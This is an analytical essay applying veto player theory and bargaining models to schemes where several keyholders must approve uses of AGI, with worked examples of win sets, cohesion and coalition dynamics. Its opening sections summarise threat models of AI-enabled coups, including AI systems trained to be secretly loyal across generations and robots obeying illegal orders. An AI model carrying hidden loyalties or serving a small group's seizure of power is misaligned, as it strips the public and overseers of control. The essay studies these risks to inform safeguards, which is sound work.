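# Veto player theory and the protection offered by multiple AGI keyholders

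## Why several people might hold the keys to AGI, and what that leaves unsettled

Veto player theory explains how policy changes, or fails to change, when several actors have to agree to it. Political scientists developed it to study presidents, parliaments and coalition governments. It also bears on the newer problem of who should be able to direct artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. A number of published schemes would require several people, institutions or states to approve any use of the most powerful systems, much as two officers must both turn a key to launch some nuclear missiles. It is fairly clear how such a rule might protect the keyholders from one another, but much less clear how it would protect everyone else.

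### Why AGI makes rule by one person easier

Nobody has ever ruled a country alone. A ruler needs soldiers to apply force, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. Any of these people can refuse, as when soldiers decline to fire on a crowd or officials deliberately lose paperwork. Most of the time they comply, and many dictators have found enough people willing to help them. But even a dictator has to keep many people content or frightened, which leaves some power spread across society.

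In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence. A ruler has to earn and keep a soldier's allegiance, whereas a developer could train a machine to be loyal. This might happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace its soldiers while tension with a rival power is rising, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots would carry out some illegal orders.

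Other routes are harder to see from outside. A company head who has already replaced the engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. That generation would design the one after it, and so on, until systems with a hidden allegiance were running parts of an army. Alternatively, a few executives and officials might keep the best systems to themselves. Forethought estimates that if AI came to need no more computation than a human brain does for the same work, a leading project could run one to ten billion copies by 2030, each working about five times a person's hours. A plotter also wouldn't need the whole army, since a few battalions have carried out successful coups when the other forces didn't intervene.

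The period after a seizure of power matters most for any plan to share control. A coup leader today owes something to the people who helped. Forethought points out that with AGI, the leader could then replace everybody with loyal AI systems, "including their closest allies". Allies who can be replaced this way have no leverage unless they hold something the leader still needs, and a key to the AGI might be one such thing.

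Ordinary people could also lose their leverage without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. In its overview *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that a government that taxes workers has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive, but loses that reason if nearly all its revenue comes from AI companies. Hadshar warned in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that a small elite could gain control in practice through gradual change. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations still constrained the American presidency as its power expanded, and that AI removes those limitations.

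States may find it hard to keep humans in the jobs that matter over time. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against everyone else's AI-run forces.

All this depends on AI outperforming top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategic planning, and on its makers giving it the wrong loyalties. Forethought itself expects strong pressure for military and government systems to follow the law. 80,000 Hours lists ways power might stay spread out anyway. For instance, many companies may have comparable models, or laggards may catch up quickly. The case for shared keys would then be weaker, because no single system would be worth locking up.

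### Requiring several approvals

The remedy is to require approval from several keyholders before anyone can put the AGI to a given use. A keyholder is a person, body or state whose approval counts towards permission. The requirement might be legal, or it might be cryptographic, so that the system does not run without enough valid signatures. In both cases, it is meant to deliberately recreate a check that existed without anyone designing it, when leaders needed soldiers and officials who might refuse.

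Sharing the keys to an AI system is different from giving several parties their own systems. Forethought recommends giving several independent parties access to advanced AI and buying military systems from more than one supplier. Each party can then act alone, and the others can use their own systems to push back. Under a key rule, no party can act alone, and there may be only one system. A society could do both, but a key rule carries a greater risk of collusion because the keyholders must work together to do anything.

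A rule of this sort usually has a threshold. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n keyholders can give permission, so it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block. A veto player is an actor whose agreement is necessary for a change, so a keyholder is a veto player only if the others cannot go ahead without it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold a key and any two keys are enough. If one of them refuses, the other two can still proceed, so none of the three is a veto player.

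The same holds for every threshold short of unanimity. When k is smaller than n, the other n − 1 keyholders can meet the threshold without Ana.

| Rule | Approvals needed | Refusals that block | Veto players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

A rule can also create a veto player by naming one. If permission requires the president and either of two judges, the president is a veto player and neither judge is, though the judges can block by refusing together. And all such counts assume that keyholders make up their own minds. If Ben does whatever Ana tells him, then under the 2-of-3 rule Ana can run the system by herself. (How far apart the keyholders' wishes lie matters too, and veto player theory has a geometry for that.)

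The effect of a keyholder's refusal depends on the status quo, which is whatever continues if the keyholders don't agree. If the AGI stands idle until they approve, a refusal means that nothing happens. But if the AGI already runs a surveillance programme and the keyholders must be unanimous to stop it, one who profits from the programme can use his veto to protect this abuse indefinitely.

### Two kinds of abuse

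Abuse of AGI here means using it to serve the people who control it at the expense of others who have no effective way to refuse. The term needs a specific definition because almost any use of power leaves somebody worse off. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* draws on the sociologist Max Weber and defines power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". A government that collects taxes from unwilling people has power in this sense, and may be using it well. Accidents and honest misjudgements are a separate problem, even when they do great damage.

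Abuse of an AGI can harm keyholders as well as outsiders, the people who are affected by how the AGI is used but have no key. In single-leader abuse, one keyholder uses the AGI for private power against the other keyholders and the outsiders. In joint abuse, all the keyholders approve a use that benefits them at the outsiders' expense.

Suppose three officials hold the keys to a country's AGI, and all three must approve its use. One of them wants to use security robots to arrest the other two, and then to cancel the next election. This is single-leader abuse, and the plan fails as long as the lock works, because the other two would have to approve their own arrest.

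Now suppose that all three officials are afraid of losing the election. They approve a programme in which the AGI tracks opposition organisers and journalists, and they agree to divide the high offices among themselves permanently. This is joint abuse, but nobody has forged a signature or bypassed a check, so an auditor who looked only at the approvals would find nothing wrong. Adding a fourth keyholder would help if that person were likely to refuse, but not if they would approve the programme in return for a share of the offices.

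If only two of three keyholders must agree to use the AGI, any two can use it against the third, who then has hardly more protection than an outsider.

The distinction also limits a common reason for optimism. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders would have good reason to want strong protections against AI-enabled coups if they did not know who would come out on top, and 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about powerful people who might otherwise lose out to their rivals. This seems right about abuse by a single leader, because these people fear one another. But that fear gives them no comparable motive to guard against an arrangement among themselves that suits them all.

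80,000 Hours also describes a hypothetical scenario in which shared control fails less visibly. The US government puts all American AI development under a council of nine government officials and company executives. One company, Apex, gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Three votes can neither pass nor block a proposal under majority rule, though they could block one if seven votes were required. Yet by 2035 the AI systems of Apex and a second company draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options, and the two companies' security protocols determine what information reaches the other members. The executives could seize the council outright but don't need to, because every major decision already goes their way.

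The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence of anything, but it does expose a weakness in counting keys. The other members approve, but some of them have been misled, so this is not quite joint abuse as defined above, nor quite a leader overriding colleagues. The outsiders would have trouble telling these cases apart, and the record of votes would not help them.

### How likely is control by a few?

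In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a writer under the username nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The piece appeared in November on the forum LessWrong as a link to Forethought's newsletter. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Doubt about either assumption lowers the probability of this kind of future. If there is an even chance that both hold, for example, the probability is about 12%.

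The 23% figure rests largely on personal judgement. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and the method as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are finer-grained gut estimates. The figure is better read as one informed person's degree of worry than as a measurement, and it is too imprecise for its second digit to matter much.

The breakdown by route is more useful for thinking about keys. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. The chief obstacle on those routes is the company's home government, which could notice the firm's growing power and step in. The government therefore already works as something like a veto player over the company, and nonplus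 thinks that this helps. On the alliance route, the head of government and the company join forces instead of checking each other, so if each held a key, the alliance would have both.

A workable set of keyholders, such as three officials or a council of nine, would usually have fewer than 25 members. If such a group used its AGI to take charge of the future, that would count as the outcome nonplus is estimating, even if every approval had been genuine.

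Nobody has yet run an AGI under a rule of this kind, so the evidence about how keyholders would behave is indirect. It includes formal models of vetoes and bargaining, laboratory experiments in which small groups share a decision, statistical comparisons of countries with many and few veto players, and histories of juntas and other collective leaderships. More closely related evidence comes from the records of nuclear launch rules and shared digital keys, disputes over who can say no at today's AI companies, and the texts of the schemes themselves. In the historical and statistical evidence, it can be hard to tell how much of the rulers' restraint was due to the veto, because those rulers, however many of them had to agree, also governed through soldiers and officials who could refuse.

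## The spatial model: number, distance and cohesion

Political scientists used to compare governments mostly by contrasting presidential systems with parliamentary ones, or two-party systems with multiparty ones. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed measuring all of them by how far policy can move from where it is, given whose agreement a change needs and what those people want. Italy and the United States have different kinds of executive and different party systems, but Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, grouped them together because both have many veto players, meaning actors who can block a law. He put Britain and Greece in the other group because each has only one.

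This reasoning applies to keyholders with little change, because it doesn't require the actors to be parties or parliaments. It does require that their preferences can be plotted as positions on a diagram.

### Positions on a line

A line from 0 to 100 can represent whose ends an AGI serves. At 0 it serves only publicly authorised ends, and at 100 it serves only the keyholders. The status quo is 10, so the keyholders already get a small private advantage. Each keyholder has an ideal point, the outcome he or she likes best, and prefers outcomes closer to it. A keyholder with an ideal point of 40 likes 30 and 50 equally, and prefers both to 10.

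A keyholder at 40 is 30 points above a status quo of 10, and so will accept anything up to 30 points on the other side, which is 70. (An indifferent keyholder counts as a yes in all these examples.) In general, a keyholder whose ideal point x lies above the status quo s accepts everything from s to 2x − s. A colleague at 50 accepts anything from 10 to 90, and one at 60 accepts everything from 10 to the top of the scale. If all three must agree, they can move to any point between 10 and 70. This range is the win set, the outcomes that everyone whose consent is needed prefers to the status quo.

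None of these keyholders is an extremist. Nobody wants 70, and the keyholder at 40 would find it no better than the status quo of 10. But 50 would pass easily, since all three much prefer it to 10. The outsiders would presumably prefer 0, but the calculation leaves out their preferences because they have no key.

Tsebelis uses the size of the win set as a proxy for policy stability. If the win set is small, any change will be minor, and people may not bother with a minor change that takes effort. For outsiders, the win set's upper limit matters more than its size. A win set from 0 to 10 is as wide as one from 10 to 20, but the first could only improve their position.

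The unanimity core is the set of outcomes that nobody can change without making at least one veto player worse off. On a line, it runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, here from 40 to 60. If the AGI were already at 55, a move up would displease the keyholders at 40 and 50, and a move down would displease the one at 60. The status quo of 10 lies outside the core, so all three can agree to move away from it.

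### What one more keyholder adds

Tsebelis argues that adding a veto player never makes the win set larger, because any outcome that four players all prefer to the status quo is also one that any three of them prefer. This holds whatever the players' positions and however many issues they are deciding. But the win set may stay the same, so adding a veto player doesn't always add protection.

Suppose the status quo is at 10 and the designers of a key system add a fourth keyholder to the three at 40, 50 and 60. A newcomer at 55 accepts any move up to 100, so the limit stays at 70. A newcomer at 15 accepts nothing above 20, so the limit falls to 20. A newcomer at 5 wants to move down while the others want to move up, so no change can pass.

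The newcomer at 55 is an example of absorption. Tsebelis first applied the term to legislative chambers with identical party make-up, which he counted as one player. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he extended it to anyone whose ideal point lies inside the unanimity core of the existing players, however many issues are involved.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the existing players all prefer some outcome X to the status quo, and the newcomer does not. A line halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates the existing players' ideal points, which are on X's side, from the newcomer's. The core is the area that the existing players' ideal points enclose, so all of it is on X's side. The newcomer therefore cannot be in the core.

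The French president's power to refuse to sign government ordinances illustrates this rule. It adds no constraint when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. But when François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he used it to block ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

The right-wing majority got around Mitterrand by using an alternative route, and a key system may contain one as well. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter in Tsebelis (2025), *Changing the Rules*, explains that for constitutional amendments, adding a constraint never shrinks the core and adding an alternative never expands it. If the designers include the keyholder at 15 but also write an emergency procedure that doesn't require that keyholder's approval, the limit is 70 again, at least for anyone able to declare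 an emergency.

Adding keyholders helps more when nobody knows in advance where they will stand. Suppose each keyholder has an independent one-in-ten chance of having an ideal point at or below 10, and so of refusing any increase in private use. Under unanimity, the chance of at least one such refusal is 27% with three keyholders and 61% with nine. If seven of nine approvals are enough, blocking an increase takes three refusals, and the chance of that is about 5%. If five of nine are enough, the chance of blocking is below 0.1%. These figures depend heavily on the keyholders' positions being independent. If one president picks all nine for their loyalty, they may offer no more protection than a single keyholder would.

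A small number of veto players doesn't guarantee abuse, either. Tsebelis describes his conditions as sufficient but not necessary for stability. Many veto players who are far apart will keep policy where it is, whereas a few may or may not change it. A single keyholder who is content with 10 will leave the AGI at 10. The protection then depends on the character of that person and of any successor.

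### Who writes the proposal

A win set contains every policy that could pass. Which one passes depends on the agenda setter, who chooses the proposal that the others must accept or refuse. *Veto Players* (2013), a chapter in *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, likewise separates the basic result about number and divergence, which does not account for the order of moves, from more specific predictions, which require knowing who proposes and who responds.

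In Tsebelis's version, the agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and so picks the point he or she likes best in the win set. All the keyholders in each row of this table must agree, and the status quo is 10.

| Keyholders' ideal points | Unanimity core | Outcomes that all accept | What the agenda setter picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60 | 40 to 60 | 10 to 70 | Own ideal point |
| 40, 50, 55, 60 | 40 to 60 | 10 to 70 | Own ideal point |
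| 15, 40, 50, 60 | 15 to 60 | 10 to 20 | 15 if the keyholder at 15 proposes, otherwise 20 |
| 5, 40, 50, 60 | 5 to 60 | Only 10 | No change, whoever proposes |
| 40, 90 | 40 to 90 | 10 to 70 | 40 if the keyholder at 40 proposes, 70 if the one at 90 does |

The limit of 70 has no practical effect when the keyholders are at 40, 50 and 60, because none of them wants to go that far. If they are at 40 and 90, the one at 90 will go right up to the limit.

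The agenda setter does not need a key. The AI systems that draft proposals in 80,000 Hours's fictional council, for example, have none. A drafter with an ideal point of 100 could offer the three moderate keyholders 70, ten points above the highest of their ideal points, and they would accept it if refusing meant staying at 10.

Control of the agenda is worth less as the win set shrinks. Once the keyholder at 15 has joined, the best any of the others can get by proposing is 20. When no change can pass, it makes no difference who writes the proposals. But a veto can be a weak power without a share in the agenda. Tsebelis found an early version of this point in the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes of the common people had become objects of contempt because they could only protest by veto while their opponents governed.

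### Distance on the wrong issue

James Madison argued in the *Federalist* papers that "sinister combinations" between two legislative chambers would become less likely the more the chambers differed. One might hope for the same from keyholders who dislike each other's politics. Tsebelis counts Madison among his forerunners, but he claims only that the win set does not grow when two players move further apart along the same line. He describes this as an increase in stability, which is too strong because the win set stays the same for some positions.

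Suppose the status quo is at 10. Keyholders at 40 and 60 are 20 points apart and can agree on anything up to 70. If the one at 60 moves to 90, they are 50 points apart, but the limit is still 70. Keyholders at 15 and 65 are also 50 points apart, but their limit is 20. When all the keyholders are on the same side of the status quo, the limit depends only on the one closest to it, so moving a greedier keyholder farther away adds no protection.

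Adding a second issue makes the hope look even weaker. The vertical position shows private use, from 0 to 100 as before, and the horizontal position shows how the keyholders divide control of the AGI. At 0 Ana has all of it, at 100 Ben has all of it, and at 50 they share it equally. The status quo is (50, 0), an equal split with no private use. Ana's ideal point is (0, 60) and Ben's is (100, 60), so they disagree completely about which of them should be in charge.

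Ana's and Ben's ideal points are each √(50² + 60²), or about 78 points, from the status quo. A proposal of (50, 60) would keep the equal split and raise private use to 60. It is only 50 points from each ideal point, so both accept. If Ben instead proposes (100, 0), which would give him sole control, Ana refuses because it is about 117 points from her ideal point. Their rivalry therefore prevents abuse by one leader alone, but it does not stop the two from abusing their control jointly by agreeing to more private use.

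This is because a proposal to move straight up leaves each keyholder's horizontal distance unchanged. Ana is 50 points away from her preferred split both before and after the change, so that gap cancels out of her comparison. It would still cancel out if she and Ben were ten times further apart. Their responses to a change in private use alone depend only on their positions on private use, so distance between keyholders protects outsiders only when it is on the same dimension as the abuse.

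Even there, it can fail if one proposal covers both issues. Suppose Chloe also has a key, and her ideal point is (100, 5), meaning she wants Ben in charge and very little private use. If control stayed equally split, she would refuse any private use above 10. But all three accept (70, 35), which shifts control towards Ben and raises private use to 35.

| Keyholder | Ideal point | Distance from (50, 0) | Distance from (70, 35) |
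|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0, 60) | 78 | 74 |
| Ben | (100, 60) | 78 | 39 |
| Chloe | (100, 5) | 50 | 42 |

Chloe has given up most of what she wanted on private use in return for progress on the other issue, and Ana has done the reverse. Requiring a separate vote on each issue would have prevented this trade.

This result relies on Chloe caring equally about both issues. If she gave private use twice the weight, she would reject the package. Ganghof (2003) points out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that without equal weights and a ban on side payments, one could say almost nothing general about veto players, because even a large number of them could easily agree if they cared about different things. Tsebelis leaves out side payments, such as a promise of support on some later question, arguing that they would make nearly any outcome acceptable.

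### When a keyholder is a committee

A key may belong to a board, a court or a state, and such a keyholder has to decide internally before it can approve anything. Its cohesion is how close together its members' preferences are.

Suppose a five-member body holds one key, its members have ideal points of 5, 8, 12, 50 and 60, and the status quo is again 10. If three votes are enough, the members at 12, 50 and 60 can raise private use, but the member at 12 won't accept a level above 14. If four votes are needed, nothing can pass, because the members at 5 and 8 refuse any increase and nobody else wants a decrease.

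If somebody at 45 replaces the member at 8, the members at 45, 50 and 60 have three votes and will all accept anything up to 80. Under the three-vote rule, this single appointment raises the limit from 14 to 80. Under the four-vote rule it raises the limit only to 14, because the majority still needs the member at 12. The body is therefore much easier to capture under the three-vote rule.

A more cohesive body might have ideal points of 11, 12, 12, 12 and 13. It can go up to 14 whether three or four votes are required. The scattered body can also go up to 14 when three votes are required, but it cannot move at all when four are.

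| Members' ideal points | Limit with three votes | Limit with four votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 12, 50, 60 | 14 | 10 (no change) |
| 5, 12, 45, 50, 60 | 80 | 14 |
| 11, 12, 12, 12, 13 | 14 | 14 |

Cohesion has opposite effects under different voting rules. The summary that opens Tsebelis's 2002 book lists internal cohesion as a source of stability, which is his result for bodies that decide by simple majority. In his 2000 article, Tsebelis found the reverse for qualified majorities, meaning any requirement above a bare majority. The win set grows as members cluster more closely, because a cluster that wants to move can easily get the required votes, while a scattered body is more likely to contain a minority large enough to block.

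Under simple majority, the stabilising effect appears when there are two issues, but not on a line, where only the middle member matters. That member is at 12 in both the tight body and the original scattered one. With two issues, Tsebelis measures cohesion by the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority of the members on or to each side of it. If r is the yolk's radius and d is the distance from its centre to the status quo, everything the body could vote for lies within d + 2r of that centre. For an individual, r is zero and the limit is d, so the extra 2r is the distance that shifting majorities add.

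Suppose a body of three decides by two votes on the same two issues as Ana and Ben, and its members' ideal points are (0, 0), (60, 0) and (0, 80). The yolk has a radius of 20 and is centred on (20, 20). Suppose that point is also the status quo. If it were every member's ideal point, they would reject any change. But the members' ideal points are scattered, and those at (60, 0) and (0, 80) both prefer (36, 32). Together they can raise private use from 20 to 32, even though the member at (60, 0) wants none. The proposal would fail if all three had to agree.

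Attendance matters too. Tsebelis notes that if a rule requires a majority of all members, every absence makes it stricter, so when a third of the members are away, a proposal needs three-quarters of those present. In the original five-member body, if the member at 60 misses the meeting, the members at 12 and 50 are one vote short. But if the rule requires only a majority of those present, and the members at 5 and 8 are away, two votes out of three are enough, and the members at 50 and 60 can move policy as far as 90.

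A leader may also exploit the order in which a body deliberates. The body can agree on a position before its leader negotiates with the other keyholders, or the leader can negotiate first and bring back a finished deal for a vote. Tsebelis observes that leaders who are closer to the other side than their members are will prefer to bring back a finished deal, because it gives them more leeway. This is a reason for a body to settle its representative's instructions before the representative meets the other keyholders.

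### Who counts, and what do they want?

All these results depend on having the right list of veto players and the right positions for them, and critics have doubted both.

Tsebelis counts actors with a formal veto and the parties in a governing coalition, so he excludes a British-style upper chamber that can only delay laws. He accepts that an army or a well-placed committee chairman may block policy in practice, and that studies of a single country have to include them. Ganghof worries that this gives scholars too much freedom, because an analyst who can change the list after seeing the result can explain almost anything. He cites a study by Bonoli in which a powerful British government made concessions on pension reform despite having no obvious veto player to satisfy. Bonoli kept the veto player explanation by dividing the executive into several players.

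The objection is weaker against a key system, which has a written list of keyholders. One can also test the list by asking whether the AGI could be put to a given use without a particular person's agreement. One might then remove a keyholder whose refusal expires after thirty days, for example, or add an engineer without whom nobody can start the machines.

Finding out what keyholders want is harder. Ganghof distinguishes preferences about policies from the deeper goals behind them, such as economic growth or staying in office. People choose policies partly by what they believe those policies will achieve, so their ideal points can move when their beliefs change. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries cut theirs too. Tsebelis took the large cuts by single-party governments as a sign that a government with few veto players adapts more easily. Ganghof argues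 that left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand wanted these cuts because the American cut changed ministers' beliefs about what high tax rates would achieve. Preferences then converged within countries as well, and the number of veto players stopped mattering much. Australia made a large cut even though it had an extra veto player, its Senate.

News that a rival state was about to deploy its own AGI could affect keyholders in a similar way. If the keyholder at 15 moved to 45 out of fear, the limit for the group of four would rise from 20 to 70 without any change in the rules.

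Ganghof's argument gives more reason for optimism about appointed keyholders. Tsebelis expects parties to appoint judges who share their views, in which case the parties would usually absorb the court. In Germany, parties and judges agree in principle that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But the parties also have to think about budgets and elections, and they nearly always end up favouring exceptions. The Constitutional Court has to consider what is legally defensible, and it became a crucial veto player on tax. So keyholders might resist whoever appointed them if the job gives them different reasons for deciding.

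Keyholders may also consider the personal consequences of agreeing. Ganghof captures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the largest distance from the ideal point that an actor will accept in a new policy, divided by the distance from the ideal point to the status quo. Tsebelis's players have a ratio of 1, so the keyholder at 40 accepts anything up to 70. If she expected voters to punish her for helping a rival, her ratio might be 0.6, and she would accept nothing above 58. If she feared for her job, it might be 1.2, and she would accept 76 even though she likes it less than the status quo. Two keyholders with the same ideal point can offer quite different protection, depending on who can reward or dismiss them.

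Ganghof's most general criticism is that researchers can't observe preferences directly. They often infer them from the behaviour they want to explain, and if a prediction fails, they can blame the measurement. Ganghof therefore suggests treating Tsebelis's work as a coherent framework rather than an empirically testable theory. Whether it fits real governments is a question for cross-national statistics, but the framework is useful to someone designing a key system because it identifies what would have to be true of the keyholders for their vetoes to protect anyone else. However, it treats each decision separately and holds positions fixed, whereas *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* takes an intertemporal approach.

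### Vetoes that protect a bad status quo

Tsebelis declines to say whether policy stability is good. He mentions pre-revolutionary France and apartheid South Africa, where a small minority controlled the government, as cases in which the power to change things quickly would have been desirable. People want many veto players if they like the status quo and few if they don't.

Suppose the AGI's private use already stands at 80. Keyholders at 40, 50 and 60 would all agree to reduce it, but the one at 60 would refuse to go below 40. If there is also a keyholder at 90, no reduction can pass. This keyholder would have made no difference when the status quo was 10, because he would have accepted every increase that the others did. A designer who tested the system only against new abuses would therefore have considered him harmless.

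A temporary increase can also become permanent. Keyholders at 40, 50 and 60 might agree to raise private use from 10 to 55 during a crisis. Because 55 is inside their core, they will not agree unanimously to reduce it afterwards. Now suppose an election replaces the keyholder at 60 with a reformer at 5. The keyholder at 50 still refuses anything below 45, so the reformer can bring private use down only to 45. If she had been a keyholder from the start, her veto would have kept it at 10.

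The obvious remedy is to let permissions expire. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", because the present policy doesn't always continue without agreement. If the permission to operate at 55 lapses after a year and private use falls back to 10, the reformer can refuse to renew it. A rule that lets any one keyholder stop a use that all of them had to approve would have a similar effect without the wait.

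Both remedies assume that stopping the AGI is safe. If it runs a country's electricity grid or air defences, letting its permission expire could be a disaster for everyone, including the reformer. In the model, a default far from everybody's ideal point produces a large win set, since nearly any proposal is better than letting the permission lapse. Whoever writes the renewal can then add terms that greatly benefit themselves, and the other keyholders will still sign. An expiry rule therefore works best if essential services have a separate permission, so that a keyholder can refuse the abuse without switching off the grid.

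## Models of bargaining: deals among keyholders and the removal of rivals

In Tsebelis's model, each player votes by comparing a proposal with the status quo and has no reason to consider what comes next, but keyholders who met every month would think ahead. One might refuse an attractive offer because of what it would let the others do later, sell an approval for money, or help to take away a colleague's key. Economists have modelled all of these moves, and some of their results cast doubt on the idea that adding vetoes would make an AGI safer.

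### A pact among players without a veto

Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2017), in *Political Economy of Redistribution*, ask how five players would divide ten indivisible units of wealth. Any change takes three votes, including one from player 5, the only veto player. In the language of keys, all five players hold one, but only player 5's is always needed. If nothing passes, everyone keeps what they have. If a change passes, it becomes the status quo for the next round, and the rounds continue indefinitely.

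Suppose the players start at (1, 2, 3, 4; 0), where the number after the semicolon is player 5's share. If there were only one round, player 5 would propose to take everything from players 3 and 4. Players 1 and 2 would lose nothing and would let the proposal pass, giving (1, 2, 0, 0; 7). But in a second round, players 3 and 4 would have nothing left to lose, and in return for a tiny share they would help player 5 take everything from players 1 and 2 as well. Players 1 and 2 foresee this, so they vote against the first seizure, protecting players 3 and 4 purely out of self-interest.

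The bargaining settles only when three of the four players without a veto have equal shares and the fourth has nothing, as in (3, 3, 3, 0; 1). Player 5, who has the veto, can get player 4's vote for almost nothing and needs just one more. He might offer player 2 a fourth unit to help strip players 1 and 3 of their shares, which would produce (0, 4, 0, 0; 6). Player 2 would then be the only one with anything to take, facing three players with nothing to lose, and would soon be left with nothing. Player 2 therefore refuses, because keeping three units indefinitely is better than having four for one round. Players 1 and 3 would refuse the same offer for the same reason.

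The shares have to be equal because nobody would defend the extra units of a player who had more than the others. At (4, 3, 3, 0; 0), player 5 could take one unit from player 1, and players 2 and 3 would not object, since they would keep their three units and the result is the stable division above. Player 4 gets nothing for a similar reason. The other three can already block a proposal, so they can let player 4 lose any units it held without endangering themselves. The protected group has n − k + 1 members, the number of refusals needed to block a proposal, which here is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3.

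### How an extra safeguard breaks the pact

Now suppose player 1 also gets a veto, as further protection against player 5, and three votes are still needed. Player 1 can no longer lose anything without agreeing to it, so it has no reason to worry about the next round. Players 1 and 5 can buy player 4's vote for almost nothing and split the wealth of players 2 and 3. Or the group might move to (4; 1, 1, 1; 3), where the two veto players hold the first and last amounts and the three players in the middle form a new, poorer pact. In either case, two players lose and at least four of the ten units change hands.

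Requiring four votes instead of three also breaks the pact. Two refusals are now enough to block a proposal, so players 1 and 2 can defend themselves without player 3. They will accept (3, 3, 0, 0; 4), which leaves their shares unchanged, or (4, 4, 0, 0; 2), which gives each of them one more unit for abandoning player 3. Player 4 has nothing either way and also accepts.

| Rule | What happens to (3, 3, 3, 0; 1) | Who loses |
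|---|---|---|
| Three votes, player 5 has a veto | It stays | Nobody |
| Three votes, players 1 and 5 have vetoes | Players 1 and 5 take everything, or it becomes (4; 1, 1, 1; 3) | Players 2 and 3 |
| Four votes, player 5 has a veto | It becomes (3, 3, 0, 0; 4) or (4, 4, 0, 0; 2) | Player 3 |

Diermeier and colleagues prove that when a decision requires less than unanimity, giving another player a veto always upsets a stable division unless that player had nothing. Raising the number of votes required usually upsets it too. One exception is when six players have one unit each and a seventh has the only veto. Raising the requirement from five votes to six then leaves the division stable, because the six can regroup from two blocs of three into three blocs of two.

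This is compatible with the spatial result that an extra veto player never enlarges the win set. That result applies to players who look only at the proposal in front of them. Players who look ahead judge a proposal by where it will eventually lead, and a new veto can change that, so they may accept a proposal they would otherwise have rejected.

Imagine a council that runs an AGI by majority vote, with a president who has a veto and four ministers who compete for shares of its computing time. If the justice minister also gets a veto, which seems to check the president, the health and education ministers lose her protection. In this model, she had defended them only because she might be next to lose her share, and the veto removes that risk. The new veto could also be informal, since Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2013) note in *Endogenous Property Rights*, an earlier version of the work, that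 a veto may simply mean having the military or economic means to block a change. They suggest that such chain reactions may help explain why monarchs from Charles I of England to Nicholas II of Russia refused even small concessions.

A justice minister with a conscience would behave differently, of course. The players in the model care about nothing except their own shares.

### When only the keyholders' approval counts

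Most people affected by an AGI would not have even the kind of vote that players 1 to 4 have. If only the veto players need to approve a deal, the model predicts a bad outcome for everyone else.

Let n be the number of people affected, v the number of keyholders, each with a veto, and k the number of approvals needed. Blocking without a veto takes n − k + 1 people. When the keyholders decide alone, k equals v, so blocking would take n − v + 1 outsiders. There are only n − v outsiders, so they cannot form a protective group even if all of them object, and they have nothing in every stable division.

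Applied to the five players, this rule makes players 1 and 5 the only keyholders, and both must approve any change. Starting from (3, 3, 3, 0; 1), they take the six units that belong to players 2 and 3. However they split them, player 1 keeps at least three units and player 5 at least one, because each keyholder's veto protects their own holdings but not anyone else's. Once the outsiders have nothing, the allocation stops changing, since any further gain for one keyholder would be a loss for the other, who would veto it.

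Requiring even one vote from outside the inner group changes the picture a good deal. Suppose three people have vetoes and there are ten other citizens. (Strictly, a citizen whose vote counts holds a minor key and is no longer an outsider.)

| Approvals needed | How many must come from citizens | Citizens needed to block | Citizens who can keep anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Cannot block | None |
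| 4 | 1 | 10 | All ten, in equal shares |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | Six, in equal shares |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | All ten, in two groups of five |
| 13 | 10 | 1 | All ten, each with a veto |

If four approvals are required, the keyholders need only one of the ten citizens to defect. Each refuses, because the nine who had been robbed would later sell their votes against the defector for just as little. Requiring eight approvals can leave some citizens less safe. The keyholders then need five citizens to defect, but six can protect themselves and let the other four lose everything.

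The row with four approvals also shows that a single citizen who is desperate, or who doesn't think ahead, is enough to defeat this protection. Diermeier and colleagues assume that every player would rather have one more unit next round than one fewer now, whatever the amount. With ten units, this means valuing the next round at more than eleven-twelfths of the present one. Dividing the wealth into smaller units requires even more patience. If players lack it, the veto players can take everything in the long run. A government that asked for only a little more surveillance each year would be testing this assumption.

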